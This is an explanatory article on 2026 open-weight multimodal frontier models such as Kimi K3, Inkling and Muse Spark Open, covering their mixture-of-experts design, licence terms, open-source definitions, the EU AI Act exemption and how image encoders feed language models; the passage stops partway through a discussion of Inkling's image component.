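# Open-weight natively multimodal frontier models, and whether open licensing changes the economics of frontier AI

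## What open-weight multimodal frontier models are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be downloaded by anyone. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, alter it or, where the licence permits, sell access to it. A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A multimodal model takes in other inputs besides text, almost always images and sometimes also video or sound.

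Until recently, few models were open-weight, natively multimodal and at the frontier all at once. The most capable models were closed, so people could use them only through a service the developer controlled or authorised, and many of the downloadable ones were text models to which developers had later added image input. In 2026, companies in China, the United States and France released very large models that come close to combining all three properties, though they are not quite as capable as the best closed models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places on a widely used index of general capability on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four.

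### Weights, tokens and training

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to *Kimi K3*, its model card (the technical summary developers publish with a model). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights through dozens of layers, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An image can pass through the same layers once another part of the model has converted it into lists of numbers of the right length.

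Weights are also called parameters, mostly when people are counting them. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters, and the programmer Willison noted in *Qwen3.5* (2026) that the download is 807 gigabytes. This works out to about two bytes per parameter. Rounding the weights more coarsely makes the files smaller but usually reduces the model's quality. The most compressed version Willison lists is 94 gigabytes.

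Pre-training is the long first stage. The developer starts from random weights, runs trillions of tokens through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. The American company Thinking Machines Lab pre-trained its model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Willison's *Inkling* (2026).

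Post-training then turns this general predictor into a model that can answer questions and carry out tasks. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training changes the network's weights but not its size or shape. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on this stage.

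Post-training can matter a good deal, but its exact effect is hard to measure. The French company Mistral reports that three extra weeks of reinforcement learning raised its Large 4 model's score from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. When Amazon (2026) ran the same benchmark, Large 4 scored 30.1%.

Inference is the use of the finished model. The developer pays for training once, up front, while whoever runs the model pays for the computation behind each token of an answer. This split explains most of the economics of releasing weights, because a company that downloads the weights pays for inference but not for training.

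### Total and active parameters

All the models in the table below are mixtures of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network. Each model therefore has two sizes, that of the whole network and that of the part used for each token. Where an ordinary network has one large block of weights in a layer, a mixture of experts has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Each expert's role is learned during training rather than assigned by a person, and it often doesn't match a recognizable subject such as law or chemistry.

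Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. In each of 92 layers, a router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two further experts handle every token. The dimensions Moonshot AI publishes roughly account for the parameter counts. If an expert consists of the usual three matrices, it holds 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million. The 896 experts per layer then hold about 2.7 trillion parameters across the 92 layers, nearly the whole model. The 16 chosen per layer hold about 49 billion, and the parts that every token uses make up the rest of the 104 billion.

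The total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs, because each token may use different experts and all of them must be loaded. The number of active parameters roughly determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Kimi K3 therefore needs machines large enough for 2.8 trillion parameters but does the arithmetic of a model less than a twentieth of that size. The other models in the table also use between 3% and 5% of their parameters for any one token. This design suits a company that can share the memory across many customers' requests much better than it suits a person with one computer.

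### An API, a download and a published recipe

People often call a model "open" without saying what is open about it.

An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another over a network. When a developer offers a model through an API, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or authorises. The customer sends text or images, receives an answer and normally pays by the token. The developer can refuse a customer, monitor use, change the model or withdraw it.

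Downloadable weights remove most of that control. An inference provider, a company that sells access to models it runs on its own hardware, can offer the model, and a hospital or a ministry can run it in its own building. Mistral (2025) released the weights of its Large 3 model in December 2025 and has since deprecated it, giving a date of 31 October 2026 and recommending Large 4 instead. Anyone who kept a copy of Large 3 can keep running it.

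The hosted and downloadable versions of a model may differ even when they share a name. Willison reports that Alibaba's hosted relative of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B accepts a million tokens at once and comes with search and a code-running tool, whereas the downloadable model natively handles 256,000 tokens. Meta gave the downloadable version of its Muse Spark model extra safety training that the hosted version did not have. Test results for a hosted model may therefore not hold for the downloadable one.

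Publishing the training data and code as well would let outsiders study what went into a model and, with enough money, reproduce it. Hardly any large developer does this. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, asks for. Thinking Machines Lab says little more about Inkling's training data than that it used publicly available content and some third-party datasets. Moonshot AI went further on code. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure along with the weights, including software for running a mixture of experts across many chips. Mozilla notes that a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code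 for a national model it trained on public supercomputers.

Journalists and companies nonetheless use "open-source" for almost anything with a download link. "Open-weight" is the accurate word for every model in the table.

### The models

| Model | Developer | Weights released (2026) | Parameters, total / active | Inputs | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | February | 397B / 17B | text, images | Apache 2.0 |
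| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | July | 975B / 41B | text, images, audio | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July | 2.8T / 104B | text, images, video | Kimi K3 License |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 15 October | 816B / 42B | multimodal | Muse Model License |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | late October | 1.05T / 49B | text, images | Mistral's own licence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | early November | 2.8T / 104B | text, images | Kimi K3.1 Pro licence |
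| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | November | 594B / 17B | text, images | Apache 2.0 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December | 1.1T / 55B | text only | Amazon Ergo Open-Weights License |

(B stands for billion and T for trillion. Apache 2.0 is a standard, permissive software licence; the companies wrote the others themselves.)

Unlike the other models in the table, Ergo is not multimodal. It reads and writes text and accepts no images, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory, and Amazon lists it under text generation on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish weights. It is in the table because of its size and its maker. Hugging Face's automatic counter shows 598 billion parameters, about half the figure in the table, probably because it counts two tightly packed weights as one number. The least compressed version takes 2.22 terabytes at two bytes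 per parameter, which works out to 1.1 trillion parameters and supports the larger figure.

Mistral describes Large 4 as natively multimodal and trained from scratch. Native multimodal training means training one model on text and images together from the start, or nearly so. The alternative, added vision, means attaching image input to a finished language model and then training it further. A natively multimodal model can still have a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors the language model can read, because "native" refers only to when joint training began. Large 4's encoder has 1.6 billion parameters by Mistral's count, and Kimi K3's has 401 million.

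Outsiders mostly have to trust a developer's claim that its model is natively multimodal. When Moonshot AI released an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, it made this claim because it had trained the model on 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, as Mehta reported in *China's Moonshot releases a new open-source model Kimi K2.5* (2026). Without the data recipe, nobody else can check how many of those tokens were images or how early in training they were introduced.

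Meta likewise calls Muse Spark Open natively multimodal, in a model card that the AI researcher Lambert quotes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). The hosted Muse Spark takes text, images, video, audio and PDF documents, according to the software vendor Mixpeek. Thinking Machines Lab says in *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) that both Inkling and a smaller sibling with 276 billion parameters reason natively over audio and images.

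### From Llama 4 to December 2026

Meta's Llama 4, from April 2025, was an early large release of this kind. Meta trained this family of mixture-of-experts models on text and images together, and the downloadable versions had up to 400 billion parameters. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta then introduced no new model for a year. Muse Spark followed in April 2026 and was Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

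Other companies had already begun releasing such models. Mistral's Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, came out in December 2025, followed by Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Qwen3.5 in February. In mid-July, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling and Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, almost on the same day. Thinking Machines Lab said Inkling was not the strongest model available and offered it as a base for customers to adapt, while Moonshot AI compared K3 directly with the leading closed models.

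By autumn, the strongest open-weight models were overwhelmingly Chinese. In October, Lambert estimated that without two American releases that week, more than twenty open-weight models from Chinese companies would have been better than the best Western one. The two releases were Muse Spark Open, which marked Meta's return to releasing large models, and Beam, from the start-up Reflection. Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Inkling 2 Small and Ergo followed within seven weeks.

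Several of these developers sold access to their models before releasing the weights. Moonshot AI put K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November; TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November. Mistral opened a paid preview of Large 4 on 6 October and had released the weights by 29 October, when Stanciuc reported the release in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model available at first only through the company's own service, with the weights due a week later. By 1 December, Amazon was listing it among its open-weight rivals. Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab both used the interval for safety testing. The delay also made each developer the only seller of its model for a week or more.

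Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and any company with the hardware and a suitable licence can sell the model without having paid to train it. Does release change who pays for frontier models, what users pay, and who bears the risk?

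## What the licences allow and forbid

A model's licence determines which companies can legally run it once the weights are public, and on what terms. The terms on selling access matter most to the economics of frontier AI because they affect how much competition the developer faces from other companies hosting the model. Moonshot AI and Meta have both written licences that restrict larger firms in selling access but leave most other uses unrestricted.

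### Two definitions of open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation that approves software licences, maintains two standards that people often confuse. The older one, the Open Source Definition, is for software. Mozilla lists its ten points. The first seven are free redistribution, source code, derived works, integrity of the author's source code, no discrimination against persons or groups, no discrimination against fields of endeavour, and distribution of the licence. The other three say that a licence must not be specific to a product, restrict other software or favour a technology. Under a licence that meets the definition, anyone can use, change and resell the program without asking permission.

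AI licences conflict most often with the two points on discrimination. A licence with stricter terms for companies above a certain revenue discriminates against a group, and one that bars military use discriminates against a field of endeavour.

The newer standard is the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Modifying ordinary software requires its source code. For a machine-learning system, the definition instead requires the developer to publish the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system (including the code that filtered the data), and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". That information must cover where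 all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can obtain whatever is public or for sale.

The developer doesn't have to share all the data. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, sorts data into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may lawfully copy and pass on. They must say where to find publicly viewable data, and where to get data that third parties supply, sometimes for a fee. They must describe data they cannot share, such as patients' records, in enough detail that a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. OSI argues that the law often lets a company train on data it may not pass on, so requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

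This compromise drew objections from both sides. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network of open-source offices, collected some of them in a presentation. The Free Software Foundation would call an application trained on private medical data nonfree as a whole, although using it might be "ethically excusable". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not know whether users' rights require publicly available training data, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade. Other critics found the definition too strict. They pointed out that developers have made thousands of altered versions of Meta's Llama models without the original training code, and that none of the top commercial releases meets it.

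The critics are right that people can adapt a model with the weights alone. But anyone who wants to check whether a model trained on the answers to a benchmark, or to remove a body of text from the training data and train again, also needs the data information.

OSI's volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, all made largely for research, passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mistral had released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, which meets the software definition, so the licence cannot be why it failed. Inkling and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B similarly have an approved licence today but lack the required account of their training data.

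### How many models meet the newer standard

Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplies the data information. This finding concerns the newer definition, although Mozilla prints the ten points of the older one beside it. It describes the best-known models fairly, but it doesn't show that large models cannot meet the standard.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi (unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2). The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The team published the weights, 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. For the later stages of training, it released the programs that produced the data so that others can regenerate it. The models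 and most of the datasets are under Apache 2.0. One collection of web text is under CC BY 4.0, which mainly requires credit.

The K2-Horizon release appears to contain everything OSI requires, although OSI does not certify individual models and the team followed a definition of open source from LLM360, the project K2-Horizon belongs to. Amber and CrystalCoder, also from LLM360, were among the models that passed OSI's trial. In the team's own tests, the largest K2-Horizon model ranked first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four open-weight models of its time, including Inkling. It did worse on expert-level science.

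The other clear exception is Apertus, the Swiss national model, whose data and code are also public. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 under Apache 2.0. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and is well short of the frontier. Both Apertus and K2-Horizon are text models, so neither is a natively multimodal model with a published data recipe.

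### Apache 2.0 and the modified MIT licence

Apache 2.0, the licence on Inkling, gives every recipient a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to copy, change, sublicense and distribute the work. The licence has no revenue threshold or list of banned uses. A company may sell access to Inkling, or sell a modified version, without telling Thinking Machines Lab.

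Under Apache 2.0, each contributor also licenses any of its own patents that its contribution necessarily infringes. A recipient who sues anyone for patent infringement over the work loses that patent licence. Apache 2.0 doesn't cover non-contributors' patents or grant any right to use the developer's trademarks.

The conditions apply mainly to people who distribute copies, who must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. An inference provider that answers requests over a network isn't distributing copies of the weights, so it doesn't have to credit the developer.

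Meta has also used Apache 2.0, but for a much smaller model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer. According to Baseten, an inference provider, the licence permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Mixpeek dates Muse Glimmer's release to 10 August 2026, two months before Meta put the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open under more restrictive terms. Meta presumably had less income to protect with the smaller model.

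The MIT licence is shorter than Apache 2.0 and has no express patent terms. It lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction" as long as they keep the copyright notice. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it added one paragraph to the licence, quoted in Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The paragraph required any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" on its user interface. Moonshot AI still used a modified MIT licence for Kimi K2.6.

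Under that condition, a company gives up some publicity but pays nothing, and inference providers of any size can still sell the model. The condition is still hard to reconcile with the Open Source Definition, because it applies only to large businesses and because the definition's tenth point bars terms that depend on a particular style of interface.

### The Kimi K3 License

With Kimi K3, Moonshot AI stopped calling its licence a modified MIT licence and began setting different terms for different sellers. The licence opens with the same broad permission as the MIT licence and explicitly names the weights. It then sets conditions in four numbered sections, followed by a disclaimer of warranties.

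Section 1 requires users to keep the copyright notice and obey the law. Section 2 has the revenue clause, which depends on a definition of "Model as a Service". The term means giving a third party access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Ordinary API access fits this definition. It excludes "end-user products with model capabilities solely embedded within specific features or harnesses" and firms that only relay requests to models hosted by others.

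A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it or an affiliate runs such a business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million "over any consecutive 12 months". The clause is broader than it first looks:

- The $20 million is the revenue of the whole corporate group, from any source. A start-up with hardly any sales needs an agreement if its parent company is large.
- The definition refers to access to language models in general, not only to Kimi K3. Read literally, a firm that sells access to some other model is also covered.
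- A firm that meets both tests needs the agreement "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose". This would include putting Kimi K3 into an ordinary product.

Section 3 keeps the display requirement from Kimi K2's licence, with the same two thresholds, but the name to display is now the new model's. The thresholds apply to each product separately, so a company with billions in revenue doesn't have to display the name in a product that falls below them.

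Section 4 exempts two kinds of use from both the revenue clause and the display requirement. The first is use through Moonshot AI's own products or its "certified inference partners". The second is internal use, which the licence defines as use that doesn't make the model, "its outputs, or its underlying capabilities available to third parties". This definition is narrow, so an analyst who uses Kimi K3 to summarise documents for colleagues is covered, but one who sends the summary to a client may not be. The difference doesn't affect most firms, because sections 2 and 3 wouldn't apply to them anyway, but it matters to a large cloud company that already sells access to models.

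The licence does not expressly cover training other models on Kimi K3's outputs, and it lists no prohibited uses beyond what the law forbids. Willison notes that Moonshot AI consistently calls the model "open weight" and does not claim that the licence is open source.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta's licence has a revenue clause and three kinds of restriction that Moonshot AI mostly avoided. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says only that the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Two outside accounts give more detail but disagree on the most important number.

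Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports a threshold of $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months for companies selling the model as a hosted service. Developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay nothing. Lambert puts the threshold at more than $20 million a month across a company's entire business, which is twelve times as high. Riley's account more closely matches the revenue clause in the Kimi K3 License, while Lambert's figure resembles the threshold for displaying Kimi's name. That makes Riley's version somewhat more plausible, but a firm between the two thresholds would want to check with Meta which one applies before selling access.

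Products built on the model must carry a label, which Riley gives as "Built with Muse Spark Open". An acceptable use policy also prohibits certain uses for everyone, regardless of size. Riley says these include military and critical-infrastructure uses. The policy alone would disqualify the licence under the Open Source Definition. It could also affect ordinary customers, since a water company or electricity grid operator would have to check whether its intended use counts as critical infrastructure.

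Lambert also notes that all these terms extend to the model's outputs and derivatives, so it is unclear whether a company can safely use Muse Spark Open to produce training data. Adding a label to a chatbot is much easier than tracking a condition through millions of generated examples into another model, and perhaps into models trained on that one.

Meta's Llama 3.2 licence required anyone who used the model's outputs to improve another model, and then distributed that model, to start its name with "Llama". The accompanying use policy allowed people and companies based in the European Union to use the text models, but not the multimodal versions, which also accepted images.

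### One firm under four licences

Suppose a firm earns $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month, and has far fewer than 100 million users. It first uses a model internally, then builds it into a product, then sells API access to it from its own machines, and finally trains a new model on the original model's outputs.

| The firm's use | Apache 2.0 (Inkling) | Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Kimi K3 License | Muse Model License |
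| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal work | Free | Free | Free | Free, within the use policy |
| Its own product | Free | Free, no credit due | Free, no credit due | Free, with a label |
| API access | Free | Free, no credit due | Separate agreement | Separate agreement according to Riley, none according to Lambert |
| Training on outputs | No restriction | No restriction | No express term, but see below | Terms follow the outputs |

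Under Apache 2.0 and the modified MIT licence, the firm never has to contact the developer. It has to keep the notices only if it distributes the weights or a modified version of them.

Under the Kimi K3 License, the first two steps are also free. Once the firm sells API access, it needs an agreement covering both the API and the product it was already selling, because $30 million is above the threshold. It could avoid this by passing its customers' requests to a certified partner, since relaying requests doesn't count as Model as a Service, but the partner would then earn the money from running the model.

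Training a new model on Kimi K3's outputs is harder to classify, because the new model contains none of Kimi K3's weights and so may not be a derivative work. But the firm still needs the agreement before generating the data, because it is using Kimi K3 to make a commercial model and by this stage also sells API access. The internal-use exception probably wouldn't help if the firm sells the new model, since a model trained to imitate Kimi K3 arguably makes Kimi K3's "underlying capabilities" available to others. The revenue clause would not have applied if the firm had never entered the API business.

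With Muse Spark Open, the firm needs a label as soon as it sells a product. $30 million a year is above Riley's figure for the threshold but far below Lambert's, so whether the firm then needs Meta's agreement to sell API access depends on which figure is right. In the last step, it would have to assume that the use policy and the label requirement carry over to its new model, or train on a different model's outputs.

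### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the licence also affects the developer's legal duties. Article 53 of the AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, to supply documentation to companies that build on the model, to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and to publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two.

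For a model to count as open source under the EU AI Act, its provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. The Act doesn't require the code or the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires, so a model can meet the Act's conditions and still fail that definition.

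The Act's preamble accepts licences that require credit to the original developer. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give examples of terms that disqualify a licence, including limits to research or non-commercial use, restrictions that apply above a certain number of users, and requirements to get a separate commercial licence in particular cases. Apache 2.0 clearly passes. The modified MIT licence is borderline because it requires large users to give credit but doesn't restrict what they do. The Kimi K3 License and the Muse Model License both require some sellers to enter a separate agreement, so they fail on the Commission's reading.

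For the largest models, even a perfect licence isn't enough. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in September 2026. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training is six operations per active parameter per token:

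training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, Inkling's pre-training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, slightly over the threshold, so it probably doesn't qualify for the exemption despite its Apache licence. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has only 17 billion active parameters and would need about 98 trillion. Every K2-Horizon model is below half the threshold. Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider may contest, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold.

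The exemption exists because public weights and documentation already give outsiders much of the information that the two documentation duties would provide. It lapses at this point because publication does not reduce the harm a very capable model could cause, and a developer cannot recall published weights if a danger comes to light. The Act therefore requires providers of systemic-risk models, whatever the licence, to test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

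The exemption never spared open-source providers much, since they still have to publish the summary of training content. These summaries can be much less detailed than what OSI requires. The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (July 2026) assessed the summary Meta had published for the closed version of its model. The lab gave the summary as a whole full marks for completeness, but 50 out of 100 for clarity and about 35 for accessibility.

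The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to fine providers from August 2026. The European exemption now makes little difference to the models at the centre of the licensing dispute, since most are likely to be too large to qualify, under a licence that doesn't qualify, or both.

### Whether anyone can enforce these terms

A copyright licence permits something that the law would otherwise forbid. If copyright doesn't protect weights, nobody needs a licence to copy them, and the licence's conditions lose much of their force. OSI takes no position on whether copyright applies and expects courts to clarify this. In the meantime, it requires developers to state explicitly that anyone may freely use the parameters.

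The argument against copyright in model weights starts from human authorship. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* that the labour of compiling a telephone directory doesn't earn copyright without some creativity. In 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author. An optimisation program sets the value of each weight, and no person chooses or could predict it. The weights are also functional, and US copyright doesn't cover methods of operation.

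Those who favour protection reply that people make creative choices throughout training, when they select data, write examples of good answers and decide which behaviour to reward. Copyright also protects compiled machine code, even though a program generated it. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates text that a programmer wrote, whereas training derives most of the weights from other people's writing and pictures. The developer probably has the strongest claim to copyright in the code that accompanies the weights, but a provider can often do without that code. Kimi K3's download page, for example, explains how to run the model with vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs that Moonshot AI doesn't control.

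Courts have begun to consider the related question of whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image model were not an infringing copy. Neither case decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights.

Other legal rights offer only partial protection. Publishing the weights ends trade secrecy. The EU's separate database right protects investment in collecting existing data, and weights are arguably newly created. Patents may cover a training method without covering the resulting weights. AboutCode's *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0*, written specifically for models, deals with this uncertainty by granting permission under "all copyright, patent, database, and trade secret rights" at once. This works well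 for a developer that wants to give permission, since it loses nothing if one of those rights turns out not to exist, but a developer that wants to charge large hosts needs at least one of them to apply to the weights.

Contract law is the main fallback. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a software licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect them. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court held that federal copyright law displaced a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics. A developer suing over weights could face the same defence.

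A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. Muse Spark Open is gated on Hugging Face, according to Mixpeek, so users must go through an access step before downloading it. This helps Meta show that a particular company accepted the terms, but it doesn't help against someone who got the files from a third party and never saw the page. Terms on outputs are even weaker, because purely machine-generated text generally has no copyright in the United States, and someone who receives a generated dataset may have no contract with Meta.

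According to Lambert, the Muse licence is unproven in court. Lambert expects many users to ignore its terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, and adds that almost no one complies with the requirement to display a model's name, which Meta and Moonshot AI have both imposed before.

The revenue clauses may hold up better, for commercial reasons. There are few large inference providers, and they advertise which models they sell. Their lawyers and investors dislike public disputes, and they want good relations with the developer when it releases its next model. Meta announced Muse Spark Open with a list of hosting partners, and Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot AI released the weights. A large provider may find it cheaper to sign a revenue-sharing agreement than to be the first to test in court whether it needs one.

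## How images enter a language model

Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab all call their open-weight models natively multimodal, but they don't all build or train them the same way. The differences are easiest to follow by comparing how four designs handle the same picture.

A language model uses a table to convert each text token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Kimi K3, each vector has 7,168 numbers. A picture has no entry in that table, so another component has to produce vectors for it.

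The usual first step in feeding an image to a language model is to cut it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in total. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. Model designs differ in how they turn those numbers into a vector and in which weights change during training.

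Training changes a model's weights using gradients. After the model predicts a token, the training program computes the loss, a number that is higher when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. The program then works backwards through the network to compute each weight's gradient, which measures how a slight change in that weight would affect the loss. Developers can freeze part of a network so that its weights stay fixed while training changes the rest.

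### A finished encoder attached to a finished language model

LLaVA, a 2023 research model, joined two existing networks. Its vision encoder was OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for an image and another image's caption. This is called contrastive training. LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, was trained only on text.

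The 256 patches enter the encoder together. In every layer, each patch's vector takes in information from all the others, so the vector for a patch of brown fur comes to reflect the dog around it. The encoder outputs 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers. The language model in the larger LLaVA took vectors of 5,120 numbers, so a connector, in this case a single matrix of about 5 million weights, converted each vector to that length. The language model then processed the 256 converted vectors alongside those of the user's question.

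LLaVA's developers first froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the connector between them, on about 600,000 captioned images. They then trained the connector and the language model on conversations about images, with the encoder still frozen. In both stages, the loss covered only the text of the answer.

Some developers still train only a linear adapter when they first connect the vision encoder, as the South Korean company Naver did in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026). For *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), Naver used the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL but left it unfrozen throughout so that it could adapt to Korean material.

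Later training cannot restore visual details that a frozen encoder drops. Contrastive training does little to preserve details that captions rarely mention, such as how many buttons a coat has or which way a cup's handle points. Low resolution also loses detail. If the software shrinks a screenshot from 1,792 pixels wide to 224, a letter 16 pixels high becomes 2 pixels high, too small for any encoder to read. Training the language model on image conversations can also weaken its text skills unless the developer includes enough ordinary text in the training data.

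### An encoder trained together with the language model

Kimi K3 has the same chain of encoder, connector and language model, but all three are trained together. Its encoder has 27 layers and began from random weights, according to AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a page for a copy of the encoder extracted from the published model. After the last layer, the model joins the vectors of each two-by-two block of patches end to end, which turns four vectors of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096. A connector with two matrices then converts that vector into one of 7,168 numbers, the size the language model uses, according to the weights listed in Hugging Face's *MoonViT V2*. The dog photograph ends up as 64 vectors.

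Suppose the training text after the photograph is "a dog asleep on a red sofa". The model's prediction of "red" depends on those 64 vectors, so the gradient of the loss at that word runs back through the language model and the connector into the encoder. If the encoder's output lacks the colour, training adjusts the encoder's weights. The image positions normally add nothing to the loss, because the model has no list of possible patches from which to predict the next one.

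Moonshot AI's earlier model, Kimi K2.5, used an image encoder that started from SigLIP, a contrastive encoder from Google. For K3, Moonshot AI compared this approach with training the encoder from scratch. It found that the SigLIP version had persistently larger gradients in the encoder, with frequent spikes, while the version trained from scratch did as well on vision tests. This is good evidence that a very large model doesn't need to start from a contrastive encoder. A small team with far fewer images may still do better by starting from an existing one.

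Joint training makes the engineering harder because batches contain different numbers and sizes of images, so the chips that hold the encoder can be overloaded at one step and nearly idle at the next. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system that puts a copy of the encoder, which is small, on every chip and spreads the images evenly across the chips. The system keeps only the encoder's final vectors, trains the language model on them, and then runs the encoder again to compute the encoder's gradients. Moonshot AI reports that this training is 90% as efficient as text-only training.

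A trained model can also ignore the image and answer from the text. Moonshot AI observed this in K2.5 after a post-training stage that used only text. To correct it, the company used reinforcement learning on tasks that require the image, such as counting objects, reading charts and solving science problems whose key information is in a diagram.

### Patches without an encoder

The simplest design multiplies each patch by one matrix and passes the result straight to the language model. For K3's vector length, that matrix would have 588 × 7,168 weights, or about 4.2 million. Fuyu-8B, which the American start-up Adept released in 2023, worked this way with larger patches. Training updates both the matrix and the language model, and the loss is again computed on the text.

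This design doesn't depend on what an earlier encoder kept or dropped, but the language model's first layers have to do the encoder's work. One matrix can register the colours and edges inside a patch, but it cannot relate the patch to its neighbours. Most language models also let each position use information only from earlier positions. Unless the developer relaxes that rule for images, the top-left patch gets no information from the rest of the picture, whereas in an encoder every patch draws on every other.

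Leaving out the vision encoder hurts a model's ability to read text in images more than its other abilities. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that a model without an encoder scored 18.0% on a test about scanned documents, while a version with an encoder trained from scratch scored 35.6%.

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is a borderline case. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes its image component as a short stack of linear layers that merges pixels step by step into one vector per patch. Raschka counts four layers in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*. The patches are 40 by 40 pixels, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), so each holds 4,800 numbers.

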